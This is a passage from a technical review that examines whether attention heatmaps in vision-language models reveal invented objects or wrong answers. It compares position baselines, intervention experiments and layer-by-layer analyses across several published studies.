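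That average also doesn't show how the layers differed. In the first ten layers, attention differed little between first mentions of real and invented objects. In the last ten, invented objects sometimes received more attention than real ones.

### Position as a competitor

Chen and colleagues tested how well a word's position in the caption alone can detect invented objects. They scored only the first mention of each object, which removes the problem of repeats, and used the number of tokens before the word as a detector. This detector uses no information about the image or even about which object the word names. They compared it with SVAR, PAS and other scores on captions for 5,000 COCO photographs.

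| AUROC | SVAR | PAS | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.834 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.814 | 0.834 | 0.832 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.739 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.762 | 0.749 | 0.722 |
| Average | 0.813 | 0.812 | 0.797 |

In the first three models, which all build on the Vicuna language model, SVAR has no real advantage over position. In the other three, it is ahead by 0.04 to 0.05. The difference is clearer in AUPRC for Qwen3-VL, where SVAR reaches 0.505 and position 0.372, against 0.208 for guessing. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because Chen and colleagues used 500 labelled images to choose the layers for these three models, while position has nothing to tune. But tuning seems unlikely to account for a gap as large as Qwen3-VL's.

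SVAR scores higher for LLaVA-1.5-7B here than in Jiang and colleagues' own test (0.811 against 0.74). This may be partly because Chen and colleagues matched words to tokens more carefully, for example by not mistaking "tablecloth" for "table". Scores from separate papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

Two scores can perform equally well without measuring the same thing, so Chen and colleagues also changed the position of words directly. They took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later and deleted all the sentences before them. This moves the word forward but also removes information. In a second version, they replaced the earlier sentences with generic ones, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced," which removes the same information but changes the word's position much less.

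For LLaVA-1.5-13B, deleting the sentences made the objects look more real according to SVAR and PAS, while replacing the sentences had little effect. Chen and colleagues attribute about 93% of the change in SVAR and 98% of the change in PAS to position. The dependence on position was weaker in the newer models.

Chen and colleagues kept each caption and its labels but replaced the photograph with a plain grey image, then recalculated the scores. A score that relies on what the photograph shows should then perform no better than chance. With both LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, SVAR and PAS kept most of their performance. A measure of attention to the image could thus still separate real from invented objects when the image showed no objects. However, SVAR became less accurate with Qwen3-VL and Gemma, as did PAS with InternVL2, so these combinations do seem to use visual information.

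Position in the caption may also partly explain why these results differ from Mann and colleagues'. In a yes/no test, the answer always comes at the same point, so an attention score that works in captions because it tracks position would lose that advantage. Mann and colleagues also measured the shape of attention rather than its amount.

### Describing small objects first

An object's position in the caption presumably helps predict whether it is invented because models tend to start with large, obvious objects and end with small ones that are harder to recognise. The earlier part of a caption can also lead the model to add objects that are not there. But models don't always follow this order, and a user may have good reason to ask for a different one. For example, a person with impaired vision might want to hear about small obstacles first.

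Chen and colleagues told the models to describe the least obvious, smallest or hardest-to-see things before the prominent ones. To keep the comparison fair, they mainly evaluated objects that a model mentioned under both this instruction and the ordinary one. With the new instruction, LLaVA-1.5-13B invented objects much earlier in its captions. An object's position in the caption no longer identified invented objects better than simple measures of the model's uncertainty about the next word, and the performance of SVAR and PAS fell to nearly chance.

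Both attention scores also did worse than three methods that use the model's internal vectors. One measures how strongly the image tokens' vectors predict the object word. Another compares the word's vector with the image tokens' vectors, and the third compares it with both the image tokens' vectors and the vector of the instruction's last token. All three are simple calculations that don't need trained hidden-state probes like those discussed in the head-to-head comparisons.

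The drop was also large for LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but smaller for Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma. This fits the earlier tests, in which the newer models' attention depended less on position. Attention does sometimes reveal invented objects, but a score that worked on ordinary captions can fail when the instruction changes, and a user would have no obvious way to notice.

### Information in individual heads

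SVAR and PAS average over all heads, which can hide useful information, as it did when Kang and colleagues looked for heads that follow objects. Jiang and colleagues also trained a small neural network on each head's image attention separately. In their comparison, Zohrabi and colleagues list the network's AUROC as 0.902 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, far above SVAR's.

HaloProbe, the detector that Zohrabi and colleagues built, takes this approach further. For each of LLaVA's 1,024 heads, it uses the mean and the entropy of the attention weights on the top 20 patches, at two successive steps. It combines these 4,096 numbers with the model's confidence in the word, the word's position and whether the caption repeats the object. Zohrabi and colleagues trained it on labelled captions and then replaced different inputs with random noise:

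| Inputs that HaloProbe could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position and repetition | 0.817 |
| Position, repetition and confidence | 0.828 |
| Attention and confidence | 0.921 |
| Attention, position and repetition | 0.929 |
| All | 0.935 |

Attention adds more than 0.10 to what the other inputs achieve. Position could still explain the result obtained without position and repetition as inputs, because a classifier with thousands of attention values could estimate a word's position in the caption. Zohrabi and colleagues therefore tested the part of HaloProbe that handles attention and confidence on data in which real and invented words were equally common at each position. Its AUROC was still 0.877. This is the best evidence in the caption studies that attention contains information about invented objects beyond their position.

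HaloProbe remains weak where position is most misleading. Zohrabi and colleagues tested it on invented objects from near the start of captions (positions 10 to 30) and real ones from near the end (110 to 130). It classified 62.3% of them correctly on average. A version trained without precautions against relying on position classified 52.7% correctly, little better than guessing.

These results offer limited support for reading heatmaps. HaloProbe needs the attention weights of every head and thousands of labelled object words for training, and someone looking at an averaged map has neither.

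### Do scores based on shape pass the same tests?

It is not known whether SAE and ADS would hold up better than SVAR and PAS. Chen and colleagues did not test a shape-based score. The published AUROCs for R and F1 scores for the ADS classifier also lack a position baseline.

The shape of attention may depend less on position, since SAE uses rescaled weights and doesn't change merely because a growing caption takes attention away from the image. But R multiplies SAE's complement by the amount of attention, so R is still affected by caption growth. Even SAE alone could vary with position if models describe small objects last and attend to them less sharply. In that case, it might fail when the model describes small objects first.

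HaloProbe's data provide only indirect evidence on whether attention is more scattered for invented objects than for real ones. If it is, and total attention is the same, the top 20 patches should receive less attention on average for invented objects. Zohrabi and colleagues found almost no difference in this average among first mentions at the same position. That counts somewhat against a large difference in scatter, but attention sinks among the top 20 patches could hide one. HaloProbe also uses the entropy of each head's top 20 weights, which measures how evenly attention is spread among them, but the experiments removed entropy only together with the amounts of attention, so they don't show which of the two was useful.

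A direct test would compare real and invented objects at the same position in the caption, using only first mentions, with SAE calculated without M and ADS calculated from rescaled weights. Repeating this with captions that start with the least obvious objects would show whether a focused map provides any information about an object that its position in the caption does not.

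## Intervention studies: what happens when attention is masked, redirected or replaced

The studies discussed so far compared correct and incorrect answers without interfering with the model. Other studies hid the patches a model attended to, pushed its attention towards the right region, or overwrote its attention weights, and then measured accuracy. Some of these experiments show that attention to the right region can improve answers. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether heatmaps can be used to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

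### Why something necessary may predict nothing

A vision-language model may need to attend to the relevant parts of an image to answer correctly, but focused attention does not guarantee a correct answer. If attention were equally focused for every question, masking it would disrupt all the answers, yet the attention maps would not help predict which answers were wrong before masking.

A model can depend on its attention to a region even when the amount of that attention doesn't predict whether its answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the relevant region 20% of its image attention on each of 1,000 questions and answers 700 correctly. If blocking that attention reduces the number of correct answers to 500, the model depended on it for many of its correct answers. But the region also received 20% in the 300 wrong answers, so this share has an AUROC of 0.5 as a predictor of correctness.

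A signal can also predict correct answers without being needed to produce them. In the picture puzzles, for example, attention may simply follow the model's choice of an option. Blocking that attention might then change few answers, even if attention to the chosen option remained a useful sign that the choice was right.

### Masking the most attended patches

In the Reliability Probe study, Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of image patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.3 for PaliGemma-3B. Both drops are too large to be explained by chance. They give no figure for Qwen2-VL-7B. They conclude that attention is causally necessary, even though the shape of the attention map does not predict correctness.

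The second half of that conclusion rests on the correlations, but the first half needs a control. Masking any large part of an image removes information and gives the model an unusual input. To show that the attended patches matter more than others, Mann and colleagues would have to mask an equal number of random patches and find a smaller drop. They report this kind of comparison for disabling neurons, but not for masking patches.

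Random masking can lower accuracy sharply. To test their highlighting method on damaged images, Liu and colleagues masked 30% of patches at random and had LLaVA-NeXT-7B answer questions from TextVQA. Highlighting then raised accuracy by 25.8 points, which they describe as a relative gain of over 220%. Without highlighting, accuracy on the masked images must therefore have been below 12%, compared with 48% on intact images. Reading is especially vulnerable to missing patches because one gap can make a word illegible, so accuracy on yes/no questions about large objects would probably fall less. But a drop of 8 or 11 points is hard to interpret without knowing how much random masking would have lowered accuracy on the same questions.

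The amount of masking is also unclear. "Top 30%" could mean 30% of all patches, which is 173 of LLaVA's 576, or the patches that together hold 30% of the attention, as in the calculation of C_k. Under the second reading, a strong attention sink could be the only patch masked. Whether the masking happens before or after the image encoder also matters, because the encoder may already have passed information from a patch masked afterwards to its neighbours.

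### Weakening attention to the relevant region

*Do MLLMs Really See It* (Ou, Wan and colleagues, 2026) left the image intact and reduced the attention weights on the region needed for the answer, multiplying them by a factor between 0 and 1. The test used Qwen3-VL-8B and 100 randomly chosen questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, many of which show several objects.

| Factor applied to attention on the relevant region | Correct answers out of 100 |
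|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 14 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0 | 3 |

The drop from 14 to 3 is unlikely to be chance. Even in the least favourable case, where the model lost all 14 correct answers and gained three new ones, a change this lopsided would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The two intermediate steps could more easily be chance, because their net changes are only three or four answers.

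If the intermediate results are roughly right, the model needed some attention to the region, but not much. It still gave ten correct answers when the region had a tenth of its usual weight and would look almost dark on a heatmap. This would be evidence against using brightness to measure how well the image supports an answer, although ten answers are too few to settle the question.

The starting accuracy of 14% is far below the 59.6% that the same model averaged on the nine benchmarks in the paper's main comparison. Ou and colleagues do not explain the difference, though strict rules for matching the wording of answers may be responsible. Either way, the experiment covers only the small minority of questions that the model got right.

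It also lacks a control region. Setting some weights to zero reduces the total information the receiving token gets, unless the other weights increase to compensate. That reduction might cause errors whichever region is affected. Weakening attention to an irrelevant region that normally receives as much attention would show how much of the drop is specific to the relevant region.

### Highlighting what the model already attends to

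The "seeing but not believing" study, which found that models often attend to the evidence even when they answer wrongly, also tried to put that attention to use. Liu and colleagues darken the parts of the image that the model largely ignores and then ask the question again. The procedure requires no training of the model:

1. Use 100 annotated TextVQA examples to find the layers whose attention best matches the evidence. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these are layers 18, 22 and 24.
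2. Run the model up to its first answer token and average the attention that these layers give each patch.
3. If a patch is more than ten times as bright as every neighbour, replace its value with the neighbours' average. This removes isolated bright spots, including many attention sinks.
4. Blur the map so that it has no hard edges.
5. Multiply the brightness of each pixel by 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is the value of the map at that point. A pixel with an e of 0 keeps half its brightness, and one with an e of 1 stays as it was.
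6. Give the model the darkened image and tell it to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions that require reading text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

| Model that answered | Model that supplied the attention | Correct before | Correct after |
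|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5% | 49.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | itself | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | itself | 69.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | itself | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | itself | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3% | 83.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3% | 82.9% |

The gains range from 3.6 to 11.1 points, but only half of the models used their own attention. Extracting attention from the LLaVA and InternVL models took too much memory, so their maps came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The largest gain, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, therefore provides no evidence about LLaVA's attention. It shows that a model that is weak at reading text does better when a much stronger model locates the text for it. Most of that gain comes from TextVQA, where LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved by 27 points, compared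 with an average of about 6 on the other three datasets.

The four models that used their own attention improved by 4.6 to 6.5 points. Part of this may come from the new instruction, because telling a model to use only words from the picture could make exact matches more likely even without highlighting. A control with the new instruction and the original image would have separated the two effects. The quality of the map does seem to matter, though. In a separate test, skipping the blur lowered scores by 5.1 points, and using unselected layers lowered them by 2.4.

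Maps from sources other than attention can also be useful. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an earlier method that locates the relevant region with GradCAM improved accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 4.9 from attention. The GradCAM method also combines the answers to the original and masked images, so the two methods differ in more than the kind of map they use.

The success of highlighting supports the view that attention in well-chosen layers often marks the right place. But it also shows that a good map can accompany a wrong answer, because highlighting can correct an error only if the map is reasonably good when the model's first answer is wrong. If errors usually came with badly aimed maps, darkening the rest of the image would hide the evidence and make them harder to correct. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the net improvement equals about 18% of the model's original errors. In many of the corrected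 cases, a user who trusted the first answer because the map was on the right text would have been misled.

### Steering attention without a new image

The TextVQA experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggested that models find small text but cannot make it out. In *InCue*, Wu, Yu and Latecki (2026) tested whether showing a model the relevant region again helps because it adds detail. They used V*, a benchmark about small details in high-resolution photographs, and gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the full image and an enlarged crop of the relevant region. They took the crop either from the original photograph or from the reduced version that the model had already received. The crop from the reduced version contained no new detail.

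Both crops improved accuracy considerably, and the detailed one was only 0.5% better. Little of the benefit on V* therefore comes from supplying missing pixels. Enlargement could still help the image encoder, because the same object then covers more patches.

To rule that out as well, Wu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B extra copies of the region's existing image tokens, without adding new pixels or re-encoding anything. Accuracy rose by 12.1%, compared with 2.3% when they copied the same number of tokens from the whole image.

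Copying presumably works by increasing the region's share of attention. If the region has a share w and each copy gets the same attention score as its original, the new share is

2w / (1 + w).

A region that had 10% of the attention would now have about 18%. Wu and colleagues report a similar gain from raising the region's attention scores directly. The comparison with tokens from the whole image makes this better evidence that attention to a particular region affects accuracy than the masking and scaling experiments.

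InCue tries to achieve the same effect without being given the region's location. It multiplies two maps patch by patch to favour places that are both attended and influential. The first map is the attention from the text to the image, averaged over selected layers. The second is sensitivity, or how strongly the model's uncertainty about the answer options responds to a small change in each image token.

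Suppose three patches have attention values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is an attention sink. If their sensitivities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, multiplying attention by sensitivity gives 0.05, 0.18 and 0.06. After rescaling, the target map is 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21, so the sink no longer has the highest value. InCue then finds the window with the highest total and increases the values inside it. It adjusts the image tokens in small steps, usually six, to move the model's attention towards this target, and recalculates the target after each step.

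With images at full resolution, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on three tests of fine detail from 67.8% to 70.5%. The largest gain in the comparison was for InternVL3-8B on V*, from 70.7% to 79.6%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Wu and colleagues report every method's results at its best setting and step.

A simpler version, which steered attention towards the sensitivity map alone, barely improved accuracy. That map was nearly uniform, so the attention spread out and missed the person the question was about. The combined target avoids this problem, but if both maps favour the wrong object, each step will strengthen attention to that object.

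InCue's gains are also difficult to attribute to attention alone. Changing an image token alters both its key vector and its value vector, so the model also receives different information from the token. This is less of a problem in the experiment with copied tokens, because the copies have the same content as the originals.

### Rewarding attention during training

Instead of redirecting attention for each question, Ou and colleagues trained models to attend to the right region in the first place. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to the same question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score depended on the ratio x between the average attention per patch in the annotated region and the average per patch in the whole image. Their formula, tanh(log x), can be written as

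r = (x² − 1) / (x² + 1).

The reward is 0 if the region gets the same attention per patch as the rest of the image, 0.6 if it gets twice the average and −0.6 if it gets half. It counts only the 30% of generated tokens the model was most uncertain about. All trained models also received a reward for using the required answer format.

| Training reward, in addition to format | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
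|---|---|---|
| None (original model, no format reward either) | 59.6% | 50.5% |
| Correct answers | 60.9% | 53.3% |
| Attention to the region | 64.0% | 53.8% |
| Both | 64.3% | 54.1% |

The percentages are averages over nine benchmarks. For Qwen3-VL, rewarding attention helped much more than rewarding correct answers, even though the attention reward ignores whether the answer is right. For InternVL3.5, the two rewards differ by only half a point. The main results list 65.7% for the trained Qwen model, which does not match the result for any of the reward combinations.

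The format reward alone is unlikely to explain the Qwen result, because the model trained on format and correct answers gained only 1.3 points. But Ou and colleagues did not train a model to attend to a randomly chosen region, so some of the gain may come from attending more selectively, or from the training process, rather than from attending to the right place. The large improvement on We-Math, a set of mathematical problems, raises this possibility because the training data contained no mathematics. Ou and colleagues argue that the model already had the mathematical ability and now reads the diagrams better.

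They also compared existing models on GQA and found that those with more attention on the target were more accurate. This comparison uses one average per model, so it cannot show whether attention separates correct from incorrect answers within a model. Training could make correct and incorrect answers harder to tell apart by their attention maps, as it may have done in Xiao and colleagues' model, because the remaining errors would also have maps focused on the target.

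### Replacing learned weights with noise

*Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (Xi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned attention scores in selected layers with one of three fixed patterns, none of which depends on the question. One pattern comes from the image encoder's own attention, another is based on how much colour and how many edges each patch contains, and the third is random noise.

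Accuracy hardly suffered. With noise, it rose in 24 of 28 comparisons between a model and its altered version:

| Model | Layers affected | Benchmarks on which noise raised accuracy | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1 to 27 | 7 of 7 | +0.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 to 27 | 5 of 7 | +0.6 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18 to 23 | 6 of 7 | +1.0 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21 to 27 | 6 of 7 | +0.8 points |

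Replacing attention with noise lowered scores by at most 0.5 points and raised them by at most 2.4. On POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 86.5% to 87.5%. The evidence that noise improves the models is weaker than the evidence that it does little harm, because the gains are small and the affected layers differ between model families. If the layers were chosen because replacement worked best there, the results would also be biased towards gains.

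The lay summary of *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* describes replacing some of the attention scores with noise in selected layers. The abstract refers more broadly to replacing learned attention weights, which sounds as if the models could do without them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the replacement affected six of 32 layers. Liu and colleagues had found that layers 14, 15, 17 and 19 were best at locating evidence in this model, and only layer 19 is in the affected range. The model may therefore have already extracted the necessary image information before the noise starts. This explanation fits the Qwen2.5-VL-7B result less well, because the replaced layers, 1 to 27, include all three of that model's best locating layers.

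Which weights change within a layer also matters. The encoder's attention and the complexity pattern have values only for image patches, so they cannot replace attention between words. They could replace the weights from answer tokens to image tokens, which a heatmap shows, the weights between image tokens, or both. If the replacement mainly affected the weights between image tokens, the usual heatmap could remain largely intact.

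The result is consistent with the masking experiment, because masking removes the content of patches, whereas replacing the scores with noise keeps the content and changes only how much of each patch the model mixes in. Suppose an answer token gives 20% of its attention to 576 patches. If noise sets the proportions, each patch receives about 0.035% on average, and the token still gets a blend of the whole image. A model could rely on that blend without needing the exact proportions. Wiegreffe and Pinter saw a similar pattern on two news datasets, where equal weights worked about as well as learned ones.

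This result is also compatible with the experiments in which more attention to the right region raised accuracy. Xi and colleagues argue that the learned weights are often badly distributed. If so, replacing them with noise would lower accuracy only slightly, and a better distribution could still raise it.

They support this argument by comparing correct and incorrect answers. They linked pairs of image patches whose attention score was at least 0.1 and calculated the share of links that involved regions relevant to the question. The share was 13.1% for correct answers and 4.2% for incorrect ones. Such a clear difference in attention between the two groups is rare. The study also found that many attention scores can be replaced, so this type of signal might help predict whether an answer is correct even where the model does not depend on it.

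Two averages are not enough to show how useful the measure is, because they don't show how much the groups overlap. As with the TextVQA boxes, the size of the relevant region may also explain part of the gap, since a small region contains fewer patches and so tends to have fewer links.

### Intervening on single answers

The masking, scaling, highlighting, training and replacement experiments all measure changes in average accuracy. If researchers recorded an intervention's effect on each answer, they could also test whether dependence on the attended patches predicts which answers are correct. They could mask the most attended patches, ask the question again, and then repeat this with an equal number of other patches. If correct answers changed mainly when the attended patches were masked, while wrong answers changed about equally often in both cases, dependence on the attended patches would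 be a sign of reliability. An AUROC would measure how well that dependence separated correct answers from wrong ones.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues came close to such a test when they replaced the image in their caption study and measured the effect on each object word. But their test used no attention weights and required extra model runs, so a user could not get its result from a single heatmap.

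## Layer-by-layer studies: why focused attention and correct answers come apart

An attention map shows how much weight each patch received, but not what information the patch supplied or how the model used it afterwards. This alone can explain why a focused map sometimes accompanies a wrong answer. Mann and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, which they call symbolic detachment, in which LLaVA's attention settles early and the answer forms much later. The evidence for this is weak, because PaliGemma doesn't follow the pattern, yet the shape of its attention predicts correctness just as badly, and attention sinks could account for the early change in LLaVA's attention.

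### What the weights leave out

For each token that receives information, an attention head outputs

o = Σ_s a_s v_s,

where a_s is the attention weight on token s and v_s is that token's value vector. If nearly all the weight is on one patch, the output is nearly that patch's vector. Whether the answer is right then depends on what the vector contains and what later layers do with it. Spatial entropy (H_s) is calculated from the weights alone, so it includes neither.

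Suppose two photographs show the same dog in the same pose, once with a collar and once without, and an attention head produces the same map for both, with a weight of 0.9 on the neck and 0.1 on the background. One number represents the collar information in each value vector: +2 for a neck with a collar, −2 for a bare neck and 0 for the background. The head then outputs +1.8 for the first photograph and −1.8 for the second. If the rest of the model adds −3, because dogs in the training data rarely wore collars, the totals are −1.2 and −4.8. The model answers "Yes" only if the total is positive, so it answers "No" both times. This is wrong for the first photograph and right for the second, although the two maps have the same entropy.

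Focus can still matter. If the head had put only 0.1 on the neck, its output for the dog with a collar would have been +0.2 instead of +1.8. If the rest of the model contributed only −1, the focused map would then give the right answer and the scattered one the wrong answer. H_s could therefore predict correctness if most errors came from diluted evidence, but not if most came from poor information in the patches or from later processing.

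Attention weights also don't show how much each token contributes, because value vectors differ in length. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds less to the output than one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 1. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that removing the image tokens that act as sinks hardly affected performance, despite their high attention weights. So the brightest patch on a heatmap can be one of the least important for the answer.

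### The logit lens and the truth margin

To find where correct and incorrect answers diverge, Mann and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that reads a provisional answer from the middle of the model. Each layer adds its attention output and its MLP output to the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to score every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to the hidden state of an earlier layer.

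The truth margin is the score of the right token minus the score of the best wrong one:

ΔM_l = z_l(y*) − max z_l(y), with y ≠ y*,

where z_l is the score at layer l and y* is the right token. If "Yes" is correct and has a score of 4.1, while "No" has 3.0 and every other word scores lower, the margin is 1.1. A user couldn't calculate this, because it requires knowing the right answer.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
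|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 18 | 28 |
| Layer with the largest gap between correct and incorrect answers | 24 | 14 | 27 |
| Largest margin | 9.20, at layer 31 | 10.85, at layer 14 | 8.40, at layer 27 |
| MLP share of the change at the layer with the largest gap | 82.1% | 47.6% | 68.2% |

Mann and colleagues appear to number the layers from 0, which would make layer 27 the last in Qwen2-VL. A large gap there is unsurprising because, when the model picks the highest-scoring word as a one-word answer, the margin after the last layer is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The peaks in LLaVA and PaliGemma are more informative because they come before the last layer.

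Mann and colleagues conclude that reliability depends mainly on MLP layers, not attention. PaliGemma's share of 47.6% doesn't fit that conclusion well. Even a high share wouldn't make attention unimportant, because an MLP layer processes each token separately, so information about the collar can reach the answer token only through attention. An MLP layer may or may not then turn that information into a higher score for "Yes", and a heatmap doesn't show this step.

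Mann and colleagues' more detailed breakdown of LLaVA also complicates the conclusion. Attention accounts for 72% of the fall in the margin across layers 21 to 28, the range they describe as ultimately deciding correctness. Yet they report an MLP share of 82.1% for layer 24, which is in that range. Both figures can be right if layer 24 is an exception or if the figures measure different things, but together they don't support a simple division in which attention gathers information and MLP layers decide. The 72% may also consist largely of attention to the question, since the breakdown doesn't separate text from image tokens.

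The method may miss relevant information in earlier layers because it is in a form that the final scoring matrix can't decode. LLaVA's margin changes little up to layer 16 and starts to separate correct from incorrect answers around layer 21. But a classifier trained on the hidden states already predicted correctness with 82.3% accuracy at layer 17.

PaliGemma's scores for the photograph of the dog with the red collar changed a lot in the late layers. The score for "Yes" rose up to layer 10 and then fell, and by layer 14 "No" led by 9.57. That lead would make "No" about 14,000 times as likely as "Yes", but in the final answer "No" had a probability of only 54.6%. If "Yes" had most of the rest, the lead had shrunk to about 0.2, and the last few layers had almost reversed the error that Mann and colleagues emphasise. The early rise of "Yes" doesn't show that the model had recognised the collar,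 because the score might rise in the same way for a dog without one.

### Symbolic detachment

Mann and colleagues define symbolic detachment by three conditions:

- H_s falls by at least 2 at an early layer.
- The hidden states of the image tokens then barely change for at least half of the model's layers.
- The model commits to an answer before its attention engages with the image again.

In LLaVA, H_s drops at layer 2, stays flat for about 28 layers, and rises at the last layer. The image tokens change little between layers 5 and 28 and a great deal in the final three. Mann and colleagues infer that a map from a later layer is an outdated record of something the model extracted much earlier. Qwen2-VL's attention sharpens again at layers 17 and 25. PaliGemma's entropy declines steadily, and Mann and colleagues say that PaliGemma doesn't show symbolic detachment.

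That exception is a serious problem for the symbolic detachment explanation. On POPE, the shape measures were at chance for both LLaVA and PaliGemma. PaliGemma doesn't show symbolic detachment, so something else must explain the failure there, and the same cause might be enough to explain the failure in LLaVA. Mann and colleagues attribute the difference in layer profiles to how the models combine image and text, calling LLaVA "late-fusion" and PaliGemma "early-fusion". But both models pass image tokens through a connector into the language model, so these labels do little to explain why the profiles differ.

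The flat entropy also doesn't show that the map stays the same, since H_s doesn't depend on which patches are bright. A model could attend to different patches in every layer without changing the hidden states of the image tokens. This is because an attention weight depends on the receiving token's query vector as well as the image token's key vector, and every layer calculates both with its own matrices.

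### Different accounts of the same layers

Other studies of LLaVA-1.5 describe a different sequence. Liu and colleagues found that the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image. Layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention and showed no clear pattern, while layers 16 to 26 concentrated on the evidence regions. *DeepInsert* (2025) similarly describes strong attention to image tokens in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and renewed activity in the middle layers. If attention first concentrates on the evidence around layer 16, the sharpening at layer 2 can't be when the model locates the dog.

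*DICA* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured entropy in LLaVA-1.5 with the same formula as H_s and reported a general decline across groups of layers, not a sudden drop followed by a plateau. Grouping the layers may hide a sudden drop at layer 2, but it wouldn't make flat entropy across 28 layers look like a continuing decline. Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies used different questions and *DICA* also followed attention through successive words of the answer.

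Attention to the evidence can still increase while entropy stays nearly flat. Suppose one patch of 576 is a sink with half of the image attention, and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining patches. If 20 evidence patches then each receive three times as much attention as each of the other non-sink patches, H_s falls by only 0.02. If they receive ten times as much, it falls by about 0.17. On a graph that also shows a drop of 2.5, the curve would look flat in both cases. Liu and colleagues compared evidence patches with other patches, so they could detect changes that barely affect H_s.

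It is less clear whether LLaVA needs this later attention. Xi and colleagues' noise in layers 18 to 23 had only a small effect. This would partly support Mann and colleagues' idea of early extraction, unless the noise mainly affected attention between image tokens or other layers compensated for it.

### Could attention sinks cause the early drop?

Research on language models suggests a simpler reason for the drop at layer 2. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied individual hidden-state values thousands of times larger than typical ones. In LLaMA2-7B, a text-only model, these massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly the same size until layer 30 and then fade. From layer 3 on, attention is concentrated on the tokens that have them.

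LLaVA-1.5-7B builds on this family of language models, and Kang and colleagues found that some of its image tokens are also sinks, with massive activations in the same two dimensions as the token that marks the start of the text. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that such image tokens begin to act as sinks only after layer 2. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise found that sinks in language models emerge in the layer right after the one that creates the massive activations.

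The timing fits well, and if Sun and colleagues number layers from 1, their layer 3 is Mann and colleagues' layer 2. The size of the drop is also plausible. If the map starts out even, with an H_s of 6.36, a single sink with half of the image attention would lower H_s by 2.5, to 3.87. If the sink's share later fell to a third, H_s would rise by 1.0. One sink could produce all three parts of LLaVA's profile without any attention to the object in the question. These shares are hypothetical, and the actual shares would have to be measured.

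A sink can have this effect without gaining weight. *DeepInsert* and Liu and colleagues both indicate that the image receives less attention after the first layers. Suppose the image's total weight falls from 0.50 to 0.05 while one patch keeps a weight of 0.025. That patch's share of the image attention rises from 5% to 50%, and the rescaled map becomes much sharper.

Massive activations might also explain why LLaVA's image tokens seem to change little until a sudden late surge. Mann and colleagues averaged the size of the changes over all 576 image tokens. If one token lost an activation of 2,500, roughly the largest value in LLaMA2-7B, the average would rise by more than 4, and several sinks would add more. Part of the surge may therefore reflect the removal of massive activations instead of the translation of visual features into language that Mann and colleagues infer.

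Massive activations are important to the model, but they contain almost no information about the particular input. When Sun and colleagues set LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to zero, its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing the activations with their averages over many texts left accuracy at 68.94%. In LLaVA, the image tokens that become sinks start with nearly the same vectors in every image, according to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* Early focus on such tokens would therefore be a poor guide to whether the model has understood the image.

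Recalculating H_s without the sinks would directly test whether they cause the early drop. If they do, most of the drop should disappear. Kang and colleagues identify sinks by dividing a token's value in the two special dimensions by the typical size of its values and selecting tokens with a ratio of at least 20. LLaVA-1.5-13B allows a second test. Massive activations appear at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B, so if LLaVA-1.5-13B's image tokens also become sinks, the drop should come about two layers later than in the 7B model.

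### Disabling neurons

Mann and colleagues also tested whether individual parts of the hidden state influence the answer. They trained a classifier to predict correctness from LLaVA's hidden state at layer 31, then found which five of the state's 4,096 numbers, or neurons, the classifier relied on most. They disabled these neurons and had LLaVA answer 200 questions.

| Neurons disabled in LLaVA | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on object identification |
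|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 100.0% |
| The most important one | 54.5% | 100.0% |
| The top five | 52.5% | 91.7% |
| Five random ones | 54.5% | 100.0% |

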